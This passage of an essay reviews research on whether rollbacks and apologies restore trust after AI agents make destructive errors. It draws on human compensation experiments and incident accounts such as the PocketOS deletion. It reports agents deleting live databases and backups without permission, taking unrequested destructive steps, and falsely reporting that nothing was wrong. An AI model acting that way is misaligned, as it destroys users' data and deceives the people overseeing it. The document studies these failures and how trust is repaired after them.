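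An agent that deletes a customer table during a freeze may have mistaken the live database for a test copy. It may have known the database was live but judged the repair too urgent to wait for permission. Or it may have deleted the table by accident and then reported that the table had never existed. The deletion command in the log is identical in all three cases, and so is the rollback. To tell the cases apart, an operator needs the instructions the agent received beforehand and what it reported afterwards. An operator who keeps only a record of commands can restore the table but can't explain to the customer what went wrong.

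Unlike an employer assessing an accountant, engineers who saved the state of the project and the conversation can run the agent again from the same point, a few hundred times if necessary, and count how often it breaks the freeze or misreports the result. They can also vary the conditions, for example by labelling the live database clearly, to see whether the deletions stop. The reruns give them estimates to replace the invented failure rates in the calculation above. The problem of watched conduct remains, because the estimates will be too low if the agent behaves better in reruns than in real use.

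## Whether making good the loss restores trust

A rollback puts back what an agent's error took away. Psychologists have studied a human counterpart, in which someone who has cost another person money repays it. Their experiments suggest an argument about agents:

1. A rollback resembles equal compensation, which is repayment that exactly covers the loss.
2. Equal compensation repairs trust after a failure of skill but not after a failure of honesty.
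3. So a rollback should repair trust when people put the error down to the agent's lack of skill, but not when they think the agent defied or misled them.

*How Can It Be Made Right Again?* (Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger, 2022), a review of four decades of research, defines repair as any rise in trust after a breach, and complete repair as a return to the earlier level. Most of the experiments below measure a rise, so they can show that repayment helps, but seldom whether trust recovers fully.

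### Repayment by the unskilled and the insincere

*Is Trust for Sale?* (Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel, 2015) provides the main evidence for the second premise. In the first study, 141 Americans recruited online read that Person A had cost Person B $100. Some read that A lacked the necessary skill, others that A had been insincere. A then repaid nothing, $100 or $150. Participants rated their trust in A on six items from 1 to 7. The researchers excluded 14 people who had failed check questions from the analysis.

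When A lacked skill, average trust was 2.95 without repayment, 5.03 after A repaid $100 and 5.42 after A repaid $150. When A was insincere, the averages were 1.37, 1.93 and 1.84. The extra $50 made no reliable difference in either case, and neither amount reliably raised trust when A was insincere.

The contrast is probably somewhat smaller than it looks from these figures. Three of the six items were about whether A meant well, would deceive others or would lie to them, and readers who already knew that A was insincere had little reason to answer those favourably, whatever A repaid. With only about 21 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest gain. An unskilled A who repaid nothing may also have scored low partly because keeping quiet about $100 that you have cost someone looks like a second offence. That would explain part of the jump from 2.95 to 5.03.

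The second study measured a choice instead of a rating. Each of 137 psychology students at Ghent University watched a "Player A" solve mathematical puzzles in two rounds. In the first round, A earned money for A. In the second, A and a "Player B" earned money for each other. Both players were computer programs, but the students thought they were classmates. In the competence version, A solved few puzzles in either round. In the integrity version, A solved every puzzle in the first round and only a few in the second. B ended up €3 short, and A blamed "poor skill at this type of task", which the students could see was true in the competence version and a lie in the integrity version. A then repaid €0, €3 or €9, and the students chose A or B as their partner for an unrelated task that needed no mathematics.

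After a failure of skill, the odds that a student chose A were about five times as high if A had repaid €3 as if A had repaid nothing. After the lie, repaying €3 made no difference and repaying €9 made almost none. But the difference between the two versions in the effect of repaying €3 was not quite statistically significant, since a difference that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. For €9, the difference was significant, with a probability of about 2%.

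Choosing a partner is a harsher test than giving a rating, because it compares A with B, who had done nothing wrong. A student could have thought fairly well of A after the repayment and still preferred B. Customers face much the same choice when they can take their work to a rival's agent.

In the integrity version, A was selfish and then lied about it, so the study can't separate the effects of the two offences. Participants in both studies were also onlookers whom Person A and Player A had not harmed or repaid, whereas the user of an agent is usually the one who lost the data.

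### Repaying the victims of a deliberate offence

Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2014), in *More Money, More Trust?*, compared victims with onlookers. Two players each paid €5 into a pot, and one of them, the allocator, kept €9 of the €10. The allocator then gave the other player nothing, €4 (which made the shares equal) or €14. The 115 students either played the person who had received €1 or observed the game, and they rated their trust in the allocator on the same kind of six-item scale.

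| Who gave the rating, and what went wrong | No repayment | Exact repayment | Repayment above the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onlookers, lack of skill (2015) | 2.95 | 5.03 | 5.42 |
| Onlookers, insincerity (2015) | 1.37 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Onlookers, selfish split (2014) | 2.69 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| Victims, selfish split (2014) | 2.31 | 4.51 | 3.51 |

Although taking nine tenths of a shared pot is not a failure of skill, exact repayment raised victims' trust by 2.2 points and onlookers' by 1.1. The allocator had not lied, which may explain why repayment worked better here than for the insincere Person A. The results also suggest that studies of onlookers understate how much repayment restores the victim's trust. Overpayment backfired with victims, perhaps because people dislike unequal shares even when they get the larger one.

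A lie doesn't rule out repairing trust either. *In money we trust?* (Desmet, De Cremer and van Dijk, 2011) reports four experiments on repayment after unfair treatment. In the first, 132 people imagined that a colleague had research money to divide between the two of them and gave them 5 units. In one version, the colleague claimed to have received only 10. Participants then learned that the real figure was 20, and complained. The colleague responded by giving them 4, 5 or 6 more units, with 5 being enough to make the shares equal.

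*In Money we Trust?*, Desmet's doctoral thesis on the same experiments, gives the detailed figures. After the lie, exact repayment raised trust by 1.82 points on a seven-point scale. There was no unpaid group, so part of that rise could have come from the colleague answering the complaint. But repayment one unit short raised trust by only 0.48, and the amounts were assigned at random, so the exactness of the repayment must have mattered. In a second experiment, played for chips that improved the chance of winning a €20 prize, the corresponding rises were 1.87 and 1.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

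Desmet and his colleagues mainly wanted to know whether paying extra helps. It did when the offender's motive was unclear: in the first experiment, repayment with a sixth unit added raised trust by 2.26 points, compared with 1.21 for exact repayment. When the offender had clearly meant to be unfair, the extra unit did not increase trust further. The second experiment found the same when the offender openly announced the unfair split. Generous compensation may therefore be as unlikely to redeem an agent that announces it is overriding an instruction as one that conceals it.

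The second premise is therefore too strong. Exact repayment restores trust well after a failure of skill, but less reliably after a deliberate offence. In the deliberate case, it also works better on victims than on onlookers, and it leaves trust low. In the first of Desmet's experiments, average trust after repayment was 3.04, below the middle of the scale.

### Whether people need to see remorse

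Repayment could restore trust because victims have their money back, or because paying suggests that the offender is sorry. A rollback reverses the loss well but may do nothing to suggest remorse, so it matters which effect is stronger.

Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002), in *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, found that payments far too small to cover the loss had a strong effect. They had 225 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well by cooperating but either can gain a little more by exploiting a cooperative partner. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3.6 points a round, and mutual defection earned 0.03. A player who exploited the other took 4 points and left the other with none. Each student's partner was secretly a computer program that cooperated for 5 or 15 rounds, defected for several, then apologised and suggested a return to cooperation. Some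 students received only these words, while others also received penance, one or two rounds in which they could take 4 points at the partner's expense.

The experimenter then announced that five rounds remained. A player who cared only about points would have defected in all of them, because there was little future cooperation left to protect. Students who had received only words cooperated in 2.16 of the five rounds on average, compared with 3.50 after one round of penance and 3.32 after two. The size of the penance made no reliable difference. On average, the breach had left students with four rounds of zero points and two of almost zero, about 21.5 points less than they would have earned from steady cooperation. One round of penance returned 4 points, less than a fifth of the loss.

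Students asked for less than full repayment even when they could set the terms. A group recruited later received an open offer, "What can I do to get you to cooperate again?" They asked for about one and a half rounds of penance on average, and cooperated in an average of 3.85 of the last five rounds. Bottom and colleagues concluded that penance worked mainly as a sign of genuine commitment.

*Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression* (Dirks, Kim and colleagues, 2011) provides more direct evidence for this explanation. It reports four experiments on penance, regulation (safeguards against a repeat) and apology. All three repaired trust by leading people to believe that the offender was repentant. People also found signs of repentance more informative after a lapse of competence than after a lapse of integrity, which would help explain why repayment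 did so little for the liar in the Ghent puzzle game.

If trust depended only on repentance, repayment under orders should restore very little of it. *On the Psychology of Financial Compensations to Restore Fairness Transgressions* (Desmet, de Cremer and van Dijk, 2010) tested this with 130 students. Each student gave a partner 10 coins, which were tripled to 30, and the partner returned none. The partner then gave back 10, 15 or 20 coins, either voluntarily or because a third participant had ordered it. In a second round, each student received 10 new coins and could send the partner any number of them. The average numbers they sent were as follows.

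| | Partner had given back 10 | Partner had given back 15 | Partner had given back 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntarily | 2.65 | 5.33 | 7.71 |
| Under orders | 5.39 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Returning 15 coins, which made the shares equal, worked about as well when it was ordered as when it was voluntary. Motive mattered for the other amounts. Partners who chose to return only the original stake and keep all the profit did much worse than partners who were told to return the same amount. Generosity earned extra trust only when it was voluntary.

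The equal result for 15 coins is encouraging for rollback, but it may have had little to do with trust. Desmet notes that involving a third participant may have made students feel watched, and that they may have sent half their coins because an even split seemed proper.

In another experiment in the thesis, 65 students received 15 coins back, in real money. The experimenter told them either that their partner had returned the coins voluntarily or that the partner had needed pressure. Students rated the willing partner as more repentant (4.27 against 3.23 out of 7) and trusted that partner more (3.94 against 3.30). The difference in trust came from students who had earlier described themselves as slow to forgive. More forgiving students also thought the reluctant partner was less sorry, but they trusted both partners about equally. Returning exactly what was lost may therefore be enough for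 some people, while others also want to see remorse.

### How a rollback differs from a payment

A rollback is better than money in some respects. To pay for lost records, somebody has to decide what they were worth, and the owner may disagree. A rollback returns the records themselves. It can also be much faster, and if it finishes before anyone needs the data, there may be almost no loss to compensate.

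But a rollback often compensates the user only partly, because it restores the data but not the time they lost. A company that restores a customer's database and does nothing more is rather like the partner who returned the 10 coins and kept the profit. Students punished this when the partner had chosen to do it. They might be more lenient towards an automatic system, which has not chosen to be stingy, but a company that decides not to compensate the customer for lost time has made that choice.

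The larger difference is that an automatic rollback, unlike a person's repayment, gives the user no reason to think better of whoever caused the loss. Suppose that people who regret causing a loss repay it 80% of the time and people who don't regret it repay it 20% of the time. By Bayes's rule, a repayment multiplies the odds that the offender is sorry by 0.8/0.2, or four. Now suppose that a backup system restores every deleted table automatically, whether the agent made an honest slip or ignored its instructions. A successful rollback then gives the user the data back but leaves the odds that the agent is careful or honest unchanged.

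An agent that starts the rollback itself provides slightly more evidence, because it must at least have recognised the error. But the agent sacrifices nothing by rolling back, since it has no money or free time to lose. On Dirks and colleagues' account, an automatic act that involves no sacrifice should be a poor sign of repentance, even if users accept that software can repent.

The rollback is better evidence about the company that runs the agent. Keeping weeks of database history costs money, and the company had to arrange it before anything went wrong, so a user might reasonably conclude that the company takes errors seriously without thinking any better of the agent. Refusing a rollback that would cost almost nothing would be very informative, like the unskilled Person A's silence about the $100.

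Repayment can also reassure people that the problem is unlikely to happen again. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* reports two experiments in which extensive apologies had this effect. Victims who thought the cause was unlikely to recur saw the offender as fairer, and so trusted them more. The experiments gave some support to the idea that compensation and structural change work the same way. A rollback by itself offers little reassurance, because it returns the system to the state in which the error occurred, with the same agent and the same permissions. Unlike the rollback, Replit's structural change of separating development databases from live ones gave users a reason to expect fewer deletions.

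### Using an agent without trusting it more

A reliable rollback can make people more willing to use an agent without making them trust it more. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance each month that an agent will wipe a database that would take 100 hours to rebuild. The expected loss is one hour a month. Then the agent wipes the database, and the user raises the estimate to 5% but discovers that a rollback restores everything in two hours. The expected loss is now 5% of two hours, or six minutes a month.

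This user thinks the agent is five times as dangerous as before but has a better reason to keep using it. The rollback has made the user less vulnerable, so using the agent now takes less trust. When customers return after an incident, the company should therefore not assume that their trust has returned. Lemkin's continued use of Replit was consistent with his distrust of agents.

The calculation holds only for errors that the rollback can undo. If the same agent can also e-mail customers, the raised estimate of 5% applies there too, but there is no two-hour remedy. Users who understand this might let the agent edit files freely but withdraw its access to the mail server. The trust experiments don't have a measure quite like this choice of permissions, though it may be the most useful one for agents because it shows what people allow when they know that nobody can undo the result.

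### When the outcome matters more

Some evidence suggests that a good recovery can help more than the compensation experiments imply. Researchers on customer service describe a "service recovery paradox", in which customers whose problem a company handled very well are more satisfied than customers who never had a problem. If that were usual, people might think better of an agent after a quick and complete rollback than they did before its mistake.

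De Matos, Henrique and Rossi pooled the research in *Service Recovery Paradox* (2007) and found that customers can be more satisfied after a well-handled failure than if nothing had gone wrong. They found no reliable effect on whether customers intended to buy again, what they told other people, or how they saw the company, which are all closer to trust and reputation than satisfaction is. Magnini and colleagues (2007) found the paradox most likely after a first, fairly mild failure, when customers thought the cause was temporary and the company could have done little about it. A misfiled document might meet all of these conditions, but a database deleted during a declared freeze meets hardly any.

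Good recoveries in these studies also involve more than restoring what was lost. A hotel that loses a booking may find a better room, apologise and send someone up with the luggage, and the guest responds to all of it. Extra money alone seems to be less effective. Haesevoets and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Gelbrich and Roschk as showing that paying customers more than they lost has few if any benefits after a product failure.

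Research on moral judgement gives another reason to think rollback helps. In *Crime and Punishment* (2008), the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that people judge whether an act was wrong mainly by what the person intended and believed, but also consider the harm caused when they assign blame and punishment. If two drivers are equally reckless, people want a heavier penalty for the one who hits somebody. By the same reasoning, a rollback that finishes before anyone suffers should reduce the blame, and customers should be less inclined to demand refunds or cancel contracts.

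People can blame an agent less without trusting it more, because blame concerns what happened and trust depends partly on what they expect to happen next. After a near miss on the road, passengers may not want to punish the driver at all but may still prefer to take the train home. A rollback turns some accidents into near misses, so it should do more to reduce complaints than to get users to restore the agent's permissions. A rollback that comes after people have already suffered will presumably do less of both.

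### How to test rollback directly

The experiments on repayment concern people and money, so applying their results to agents is still an inference. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* is closer to the agent case, comparing compensation with apology, denial, explanation and silence after a robot's moral and performance failures. But it treats compensation as one of five ways of communicating, whereas a test of rollback should keep what the agent says the same and vary whether the loss is made good.

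A suitable experiment could ask people to build something they care about, such as a collection of labelled photographs for which they earn money, with an agent's help over several sessions. In the second session, the agent deletes the collection, through a mistaken command for half of the participants and against an explicit instruction for the rest, whom it then falsely tells that all is well. Participants are then randomly assigned to receive nothing, a payment equal to the value of the work, or the work itself through a rollback. They all receive the same short notice of what happened. A further group works with an agent that never deletes the collection.

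The researchers would measure trust before the deletion, just after it and after the remedy. Participants would then decide which permissions the agent keeps in the next session, with their own earnings at stake. Some permissions should cover actions that a rollback can reverse and others actions it can't, so that the researchers can tell whether participants trust the agent or just count on the rollback to undo its mistakes. Repeating the measurements a week later would show whether any restored trust lasts.

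The group that never saw an error is the most important part of the design because it estimates X*, the state people would have been in if the agent had not made the mistake. The gap in trust between that group and the rollback group directly measures social irreversibility. Comparing rollback with payment would test whether the two are alike. If rollback closes the gap after a mistaken command but not after the false report, the argument from compensation is right. If it closes the gap in both cases, people are judging the agent by outcomes. If it closes the gap in neither, getting the data back matters less for trust than either account implies.

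Such a study would have to be fairly large, with many more people in each group than the roughly 21 in the first Ghent study. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is typical of the experiments above, researchers need roughly 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two groups. To detect a half-point difference in how well rollback works after the two kinds of failure, they need about 180 in each.

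## What an apology does and whether an AI agent can give one

An operator can carry out a rollback alone, and it restores the files whether or not the people who lost them agree to it. But only those people can forgive the loss. The operator can ask them to, usually by apologising, and they may refuse.

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt argues that people depend on others to release them from the consequences of actions they can't undo. She distinguishes making things from acting among other people. A carpenter who dislikes a table can break it up and start again, but someone who has broken an agreement can't, because other people have already responded to the breach, and still others have responded to them. Arendt's remedy is forgiveness, without which one bad deed could bind a person for life. She pairs it with promising, her remedy for not knowing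 what people will do next. Both require someone else, since she thinks people can't forgive themselves or bind themselves with a promise nobody else has heard.

Restoring a database is a job for whoever maintains it. Forgiveness changes the people concerned, but it doesn't return them to their earlier state, because they still remember the act. They stop holding it against the offender, but they may still refuse to trust the offender again.

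Arendt thought forgiveness suited the everyday wrongs that people do unknowingly, but not deliberate evil. Most agent errors would fall into the first group. But she also held that we forgive an act for the sake of the person who did it. If an agent is not a person in the relevant sense, users can only forgive the people who built it or set it to work.

### The parts of an apology

Roy Lewicki, Beth Polin and Robert Lount divided apologies into six parts and measured how much each contributes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Apologies Include Six Elements* describes their research for a general audience. The researchers used a story much like the one in Kim and colleagues' films, about a job applicant who had filed an incorrect tax return. In the first of two experiments, 333 adults read which parts the applicant's apology contained. In the second, 422 students read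 the apology itself. Both groups rated how effective, credible and adequate the apology was.

| Part of the apology | What an agent might write after deleting a table | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging responsibility | I ran the command, and it was my mistake. | 1 |
| Offering repair | I can restore the table from last night's backup. | 2 |
| Expressing regret | I'm sorry. | 3 (tied) |
| Explaining what went wrong | I mistook the live database for the test copy. | 3 (tied) |
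| Declaring repentance | I will ask before running a command like that again. | 3 (tied) |
| Requesting forgiveness | Please forgive me. | 6 |

Participants generally responded better to apologies with more parts. They were less willing to accept any apology when the applicant had deliberately filed the wrong return, but the relative importance of the parts stayed about the same.

People don't usually begin an apology with the parts that matter most. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* reports that the parts they use most often are regret and explanation. These are also the easiest to offer, since admitting responsibility exposes the speaker to blame and repair takes work. A language model can produce all six parts in a second or two, so a complete apology from an agent is less impressive than one from a person.

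*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on apologies by machines, expands the list to twelve parts. One addition is demonstration, which means following through on the promised repair and reform. The wording of an apology can't provide this, and the victim has to wait to see it.

### Why a costly apology persuades more

Economists explain why words alone make a weak apology by treating apologies as signals. Benjamin Ho formalised the idea in *Apologies as Signals* (2012). The victim wants to know whether the offender will behave well in future but can't observe this. An apology helps only if offenders who will behave well are more likely to give it than offenders who won't.

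Suppose one offender means to behave well and expects to gain $50 from repairing the relationship, because the relationship will last. Another plans to cheat once more and leave, and expects to gain $8. If apologising is free, both apologise and the victim can't tell them apart. If it costs $20, only the first offender gains by apologising, so the apology is good evidence of future conduct. If it costs $60, neither apologises. An apology distinguishes the two only if it costs more than the relationship is worth to the cheat and less than it is worth to the other offender.

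Ohtsubo and Watanabe's *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?* (2009) found that people judged costly apologies more sincere. In *Two is better than one* (2023), Okada, Kimoto and colleagues tried to apply this to service robots by having a second robot apologise alongside the one at fault. They reasoned that two robots would seem to cost more money, time and effort than one, and people preferred the double apology. The method would be hard to transfer to software, because people who know that a company can cheaply run a second copy of an agent have no reason to see the second apology as costly.

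The largest test took place at Uber. Basil Halperin, Ho, John List and Ian Muir report in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (2022) that after a very late trip, riders spent about 5% to 10% less with Uber than they otherwise would have. The researchers then ran an experiment on 1.5 million riders after late trips. Some received no apology, while others received an e-mail that expressed simple regret, admitted a failure or promised to do better. Some riders also got a $5 coupon for a future trip.

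The $5 coupon did more to raise riders' spending than any wording of the apology. Riders could spend less after an apology than after none, particularly when Uber had apologised to them before or had promised to improve. A promise gives riders a standard for judging the next trip, and traffic will make some of those trips late. An agent that tells a user "this will never happen again" takes the same risk with less control over the outcome. The experiment measured spending, though, so riders may have come back for the discount without thinking any better of Uber.

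AI agents lose nothing by apologising, and they do it very often. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes a Claude agent telling the professor, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." If careful and careless agents both apologise whenever a user confronts them, an apology doesn't change the odds that an agent is careful.

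### The PocketOS confession

The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database gave an unusually complete confession. Car rental companies use PocketOS's software to run their reservations and payments. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane. On 24 April 2026, the company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it found that its credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also deleted the attached backups. The deletion took about nine seconds and went through without requiring confirmation. PocketOS appeared to have lost three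 months of reservations and all its new customer sign-ups.

When Crane asked why, the agent repeated what reads like a standing rule against guessing and wrote that it had guessed. It said it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging copy, had not checked, and had taken a destructive step nobody requested. It added, "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it," which is close to Arendt's description of a forgivable wrong.

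This apology is a strong start by Lewicki and colleagues' ranking, because the agent accepts responsibility without qualification and explains itself in detail. The passage Leib quotes contains no offer of repair, and the agent was in a poor position to make one because the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

Crane used the confession as his strongest evidence against the companies involved, though an admission of fault might have calmed an argument between two people. He put "It Confessed in Writing" directly under the title of his post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and criticised Cursor, Railway and an industry that he thought was marketing safety faster than building it. Leib counted more than 6.8 million views.

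The data came back that weekend. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups from off-site disaster-recovery copies 30 minutes after he and Crane connected. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. It also explains that a person who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the route the agent used deleted it at once. Railway extended the delay to that route.

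Crane's tone towards Railway changed quickly. He praised Cooper for stepping in fast, wrote that he had "always LOVED" the company's tools, and began working with it on improvements. He told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day, but that he had believed his company was protected. He also wanted destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Railway had supplied the parts of an apology that the agent's confession lacked, repair and reform, and it received Crane's goodwill. This is one founder's reaction, and he had practical reasons to stay on good terms with the company that hosted his data.

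The response of PocketOS's own customers, the rental companies, is much less clear. The AI Incident Database records that the deletion disrupted their businesses, and Crane wrote that some had subscribed for five years and could not operate without his software. Leib and Tom's Hardware quote Crane and Railway but none of the customers. An apology to them would have had to come from PocketOS, since they had never hired the agent.

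### The argument that an AI apology is empty

The simplest objection to a confession like the agent's is that nobody is confessing. Apologising means regretting what you did and committing to act differently. A language model has learned from human writing that apologies often follow accusations, and it can produce the appropriate words whether or not it regrets anything.

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella et al., 2025) summarises a demanding standard from the philosopher Nick Smith, who lists twelve features of an ideal apology. An agent's apology can have some of these features, such as getting the facts right and addressing the victim directly. Others, such as sincere intentions and fitting emotions like guilt, look out of reach. Smith doesn't treat the features as strictly necessary, so an apology that lacks a few may still be worth something. A recorded apology for a long wait on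 the telephone lacks nearly all of them, and callers give it little weight.

The commitment to change may be a harder problem for agents than the missing emotion. A new session may start from the same model with no record of the apology. A complete rollback also erases the apology from the agent's working memory, so only the user still knows about the promise to change.

Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, considers a further objection, that robots' apologies may harm society by leading people to misplace responsibility. If the machine says it was careless, its users may not ask who gave it permission to delete backups. The PocketOS case is a partial counterexample, since Crane read a full confession and still blamed the companies. But he runs a software business and knew whom to blame. A customer with less technical knowledge might have blamed only the agent.

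Whether an apology works on people is separate from whether it is genuine. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* reports that a robot's apologies and denials were both more effective with people who credited it with more conscious experience. People who see a mind in a machine may be more receptive to whatever it says in its own defence. If so, the fact that apologies have less effect on people who think nobody is there may not support the objection.

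However, Ashktorab and colleagues also found that people who attributed less agency to chatbots, such as less ability to understand feelings or tell right from wrong, were more likely to choose a chatbot's empathic apologies over the alternatives. They may enjoy considerate wording without believing that it reflects anything, as people do with greeting cards.

### What users can learn from an apology

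One reply to the objection is that an apology can be useful without being sincere. Harland and colleagues say its functions include giving information, comforting the victim, and reaffirming standards of conduct. Like a warning light, an agent can give useful information without feeling regret. By explaining what it misunderstood, it can help the user find the cause of the mistake, decide how far to rely on the agent, and form better expectations.

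Ashktorab and colleagues tested which kind of apology people prefer from a chatbot. Their 162 participants read conversations in which a fictional user caught the chatbot in a mistake. It got the time of a reservation wrong, cited an article that didn't exist, or suggested nursing and teaching when she said she liked solving problems and working in teams. Participants then chose between two apologies, which could be rote (only "I'm sorry"), explanatory (giving a cause), or empathic (focusing on how the mistake might have affected her). Whichever they chose, the chatbot then corrected the mistake in the same way.

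Over 1,326 choices, participants liked the explanatory apology best and the rote one least. About half of those who chose the explanatory version said that they valued the explanation itself. The order changed with the mistake, however:

- For the wrong reservation time, explanatory beat empathic and empathic beat rote, all by reliable margins.
- For the biased career advice, empathic came first. The explanatory apology blamed stereotypes in the training data, and some participants read this as an excuse.
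- For the invented citation, no apology reliably beat another.

The invented citation is the case most relevant to agents that report false results. The explanatory apology in that case said that the chatbot generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. This is a fair explanation of the error, and it implies that the next citation may be invented too. An informative apology can be useful because it lowers trust, but a company that judges apologies by how much trust they restore would count its most honest one as a failure.

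The study measured which apologies people preferred, and no participant saw a corrected mistake without an apology, so it can't show that apologising restored any trust. People were readier to trust the chatbot's next answer after it gave the wrong time than after it invented a citation or gave biased advice. Explanations are useful only if they are true, and the PocketOS agent's statement that it had "guessed" is no better evidence of the cause than the Replit agent's statement that it had panicked.

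### Whether the agent or something else should take the blame

A second reply is that the agent can apologise for its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. A receptionist may apologise for a lost booking they had nothing to do with, and guests don't find the apology meaningless, because the receptionist speaks for the hotel. If the principal is a company, it can pay, change its product and keep a promise for years. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked how far chatbots control and are accountable for their actions, participants attributed control to the humans behind the chatbots in about 31% of their comments.

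Whether users respond well to an AI agent's apology depends on how it assigns blame, and experiments disagree about which approach works better. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a small online study of 37 people, agents that openly accepted blame seemed more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others, and better at recovering from the error. In Kim and Song's *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* (2021), 193 people played an investment game on the advice of an AI agent that earned their trust and then gave bad advice. The agent was either human-like or machine-like, and its apology blamed either itself or outside circumstances. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, the human-like agent recovered more trust by blaming itself, and the machine-like agent by blaming outside circumstances.

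Ofir Turel and Cui compared apologies from AI and human advisers in *Apologizing artificial intelligence*. According to a summary of the same title by the vendor OwnYourAI, participants estimated people's weight or attractiveness from pictures, with advice from an AI or a human expert that was accurate at first and then badly wrong. The adviser then said nothing, gave a simple apology, or apologised and gave an internal or external cause for the error.

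The researchers measured reliance by weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first guess toward the adviser's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who first guesses 70 kilograms, hears 80 and settles on 75 has a weight of advice of 0.5. After the error and the apology, reliance fell by 0.45 for the AI and by 0.34 for the human expert. A simple apology from the AI did not reliably restore reliance or confidence. For estimates of weight, which have a right answer, an apology that named an external cause restored more reliance than one that named an internal cause, and naming an external cause helped the AI more than the human. For estimates of attractiveness, naming a cause made no reliable difference.

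The two causes were quite similar, though, since both described a gap in what the system could handle. The internal one was that the tool did not yet support certain features of the image, and the external one was that the information fed into the AI had not included similar images. The external version may have worked better because it suggests a narrow gap that more pictures could fill, not because people like to see a machine shift blame.

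*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* offers a way to reconcile such results by proposing that an apology works when it puts the blame where people expect it. People may expect a human-like adviser to admit fault, but expect a calculator's error to come from wrong inputs. Even if this is right, it is a poor guide to what an agent should say. An operator who picks the more effective cause without checking which one is true risks adding a false report to the original error. Cooper's statement after the PocketOS deletion blamed both the customer's side and Railway. He called the agent a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions, but he also admitted that Railway's old deletion route lacked the usual delay, and he could point to the fix.

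### Repeated mistakes and real improvement

The last reply is that an apology gains its value later, if the agent then behaves better. Apologies alone have had mixed results when they come from machines. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it didn't, and one in which it damaged trust.

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert later tested how people respond when a robot keeps making mistakes. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. After each one, it apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to be trustworthy. By the third mistake, none of these strategies fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy. Like Uber's repeated apologies, the robot's words became less effective when its performance did not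 improve. Each new mistake also showed that the previous apology had not reliably predicted the robot's behaviour.

Improvement itself seems more persuasive. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) cites earlier work in which an AI system that visibly improved after its errors ended up more trusted than at the start. This suggests a way around the problem of memory. Feeling sorry can't restrain an agent in later sessions, but the operator can remove its permission to delete live data, and that restriction will hold whether or not the agent remembers why it was imposed. A written reminder in the agent's instructions is weaker, as Lemkin found with his eleven warnings.

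Sen and Lee's own experiment tested a modest kind of improvement, in which a chatbot corrects its own mistake. They recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and said it liked Italian food. Drew then told them something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, one group read a correction on a web page, another got it from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and the third got it from Drew. Participants then rated Drew from 1 to 7.

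| Who corrected the mistake | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| A web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally, but participants viewed Drew more favorably when it had corrected itself. One participant wrote that checking and correcting its own statements made Drew seem more honest. Another said they had not lost any trust in it.

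Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to a chatbot's credibility, but this is broader than their figures support. They measured trustworthiness only at the end and had no group in which Drew made no mistake, so the score of 5.59 could still be lower than it would have been without the error. The mistake was also harmless, and Drew volunteered the correction before anyone complained. The PocketOS agent explained itself only when Crane confronted it, after he already knew that his database was gone.

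### Apologising and then cooperating

If later conduct gives an apology its value, researchers can measure how often agents behave better after they apologise. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Apology to Action*, using four language models and 8,640 short games. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, as Bottom and colleagues' students had, but each model played against a copy of itself and received penalty points instead of rewards. In the standard version, each player received 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received none and the other received 10.

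The researchers told the two players how the previous round had ended. Each player decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words, and picked a reason from a list that included remorse and repairing trust. The players then saw each other's decisions and chose whether to cooperate in the next round. In 480 of the games, an apologising player could also offer compensation by taking over some of the other player's penalty points.

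The most informative case is when a player had just exploited a partner who cooperated. The first two columns below come from the games without compensation, and the last two from the games that allowed it.

| Model | Apologiser then cooperated | Partner then cooperated | Apologiser offered compensation | Both cooperated after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 games | 3 of 14 |
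| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 games | 29 of 29 |
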